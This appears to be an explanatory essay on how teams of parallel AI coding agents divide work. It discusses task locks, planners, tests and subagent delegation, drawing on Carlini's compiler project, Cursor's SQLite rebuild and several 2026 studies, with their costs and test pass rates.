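A plan for many agents has to divide the work among them, which is a different job from helping one agent foresee the effects of its choices. Tests can sometimes divide the work instead.

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini ran 16 Opus 4.6 agents without a planner or leader. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system made the second choose another. Over two weeks, the agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel, and the project cost nearly $20,000.

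These locks probably caused less waiting than Cursor's because each covered one task, while Cursor's agents all queued for the same file. The agents also had hundreds of failing tests to choose from, and each could work on a different one.

The arrangement stopped working when the agents reached the kernel, which is one very large program. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one, so that agents could find different bugs in different files. The agents still relied on execution feedback, but a person had to work out how to divide it among them.

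Near the end, the team's new features often broke old ones, and the compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs. It is unclear whether a better plan would have fixed these problems.

Tests don't help much when each agent runs only its own. In an experiment in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026), one agent changed a field that stored money in dollars to one that stored cents, while another wrote code that used the old field. Their changes merged without a conflict, but the combined program was wrong. With Opus 4.8, all 15 runs with an upfront plan succeeded. None of 15 succeeded without coordination, and none succeeded when the harness warned the second agent that a teammate might be editing the file.

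But the plan gave the second agent the exact new format, while the warning didn't. A precise warning might also have worked, as might testing the merged program and then repairing it. Muku also developed the planning tool. The smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in three of five runs with the plan, so the benefit didn't shrink with the stronger model.

Using one agent can avoid the problem. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gave two agents separate requirements that affected the same code. A single agent with both sets of requirements did better than the pair in all seven combinations of model and harness. Assigning each part of the code to one of the two agents made up much of the difference.

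### Planners with newer models

In July 2026, Cursor's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin) compared an old and a new version of the company's system by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code or the grading tests. After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. All the new system's runs later reached 100%.

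The comparison shows that planners can interfere with each other's work. In the old version, two planners sometimes designed the same component separately. With Grok 4.5, the old version split the database into 54 packages, three of them for SQL, and accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. The new version ended up with nine packages and had fewer than 1,000 conflicts. Because both versions had planners, the comparison can't show whether newer models need one.

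Cursor had told planners to make design decisions themselves and never to leave the same decision to two branches of the project. It also added shared design documents, a neutral agent to resolve conflicts, several kinds of code review and a way to split oversized files. Any of these could account for much of the gain.

The runs also support giving the planning to an expensive model and the coding to a cheap one. With Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, building the database cost $1,339. A run with Opus 4.8 alone, apparently in both roles, cost $5,153, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*. Cursor graded that run only informally. It also didn't test Composer 2.5 as both planner and worker, so the stronger planner's contribution is unknown.

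No one seems to have published a test that removes only the planner from a build of this size with a current model. The closest controlled study, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), varies delegation instead, comparing a single Codex agent with one that could divide its work among up to 20 subagents. On 30 randomly chosen ProgramBench tasks, delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by 1.2 to 4.7 points, depending on the model, and cost about three times as much. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so the gain is small compared with the noise.

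On 16 hard tasks, they also tried a single agent with one extra instruction. The agent had to list the original program's commands and options, record what each did, then write the code and check it against the record. This instruction is a short workflow plan that combines preparation with testing.

| Model | Single agent, tests passed (%) | Gain with subagents | Gain with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
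| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | +8.8 | +6.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5 | +6.0 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5 | +2.8 | −1.5 |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction achieved most of the gain that subagents did. It cost 50% more than the single agent, while subagents cost almost four times as much. With GPT-6.1 Sol, neither added much. That model worked longer before stopping and compared its program with the original more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which fits Rajasekaran's experience that newer models make parts of a harness unnecessary. But the trend may not be general, because the gain from subagents didn't shrink on the randomly chosen tasks.

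Subagents could still help in much longer runs. On one task, building a program that displays differences between files, a team finished 16.2 points ahead of a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent that worked for 20 hours. Lyu and colleagues had told the team's main agent to divide the program into modules and test each one. They also tested a single agent with the same instruction but no subagents, and found that the instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead at four hours.
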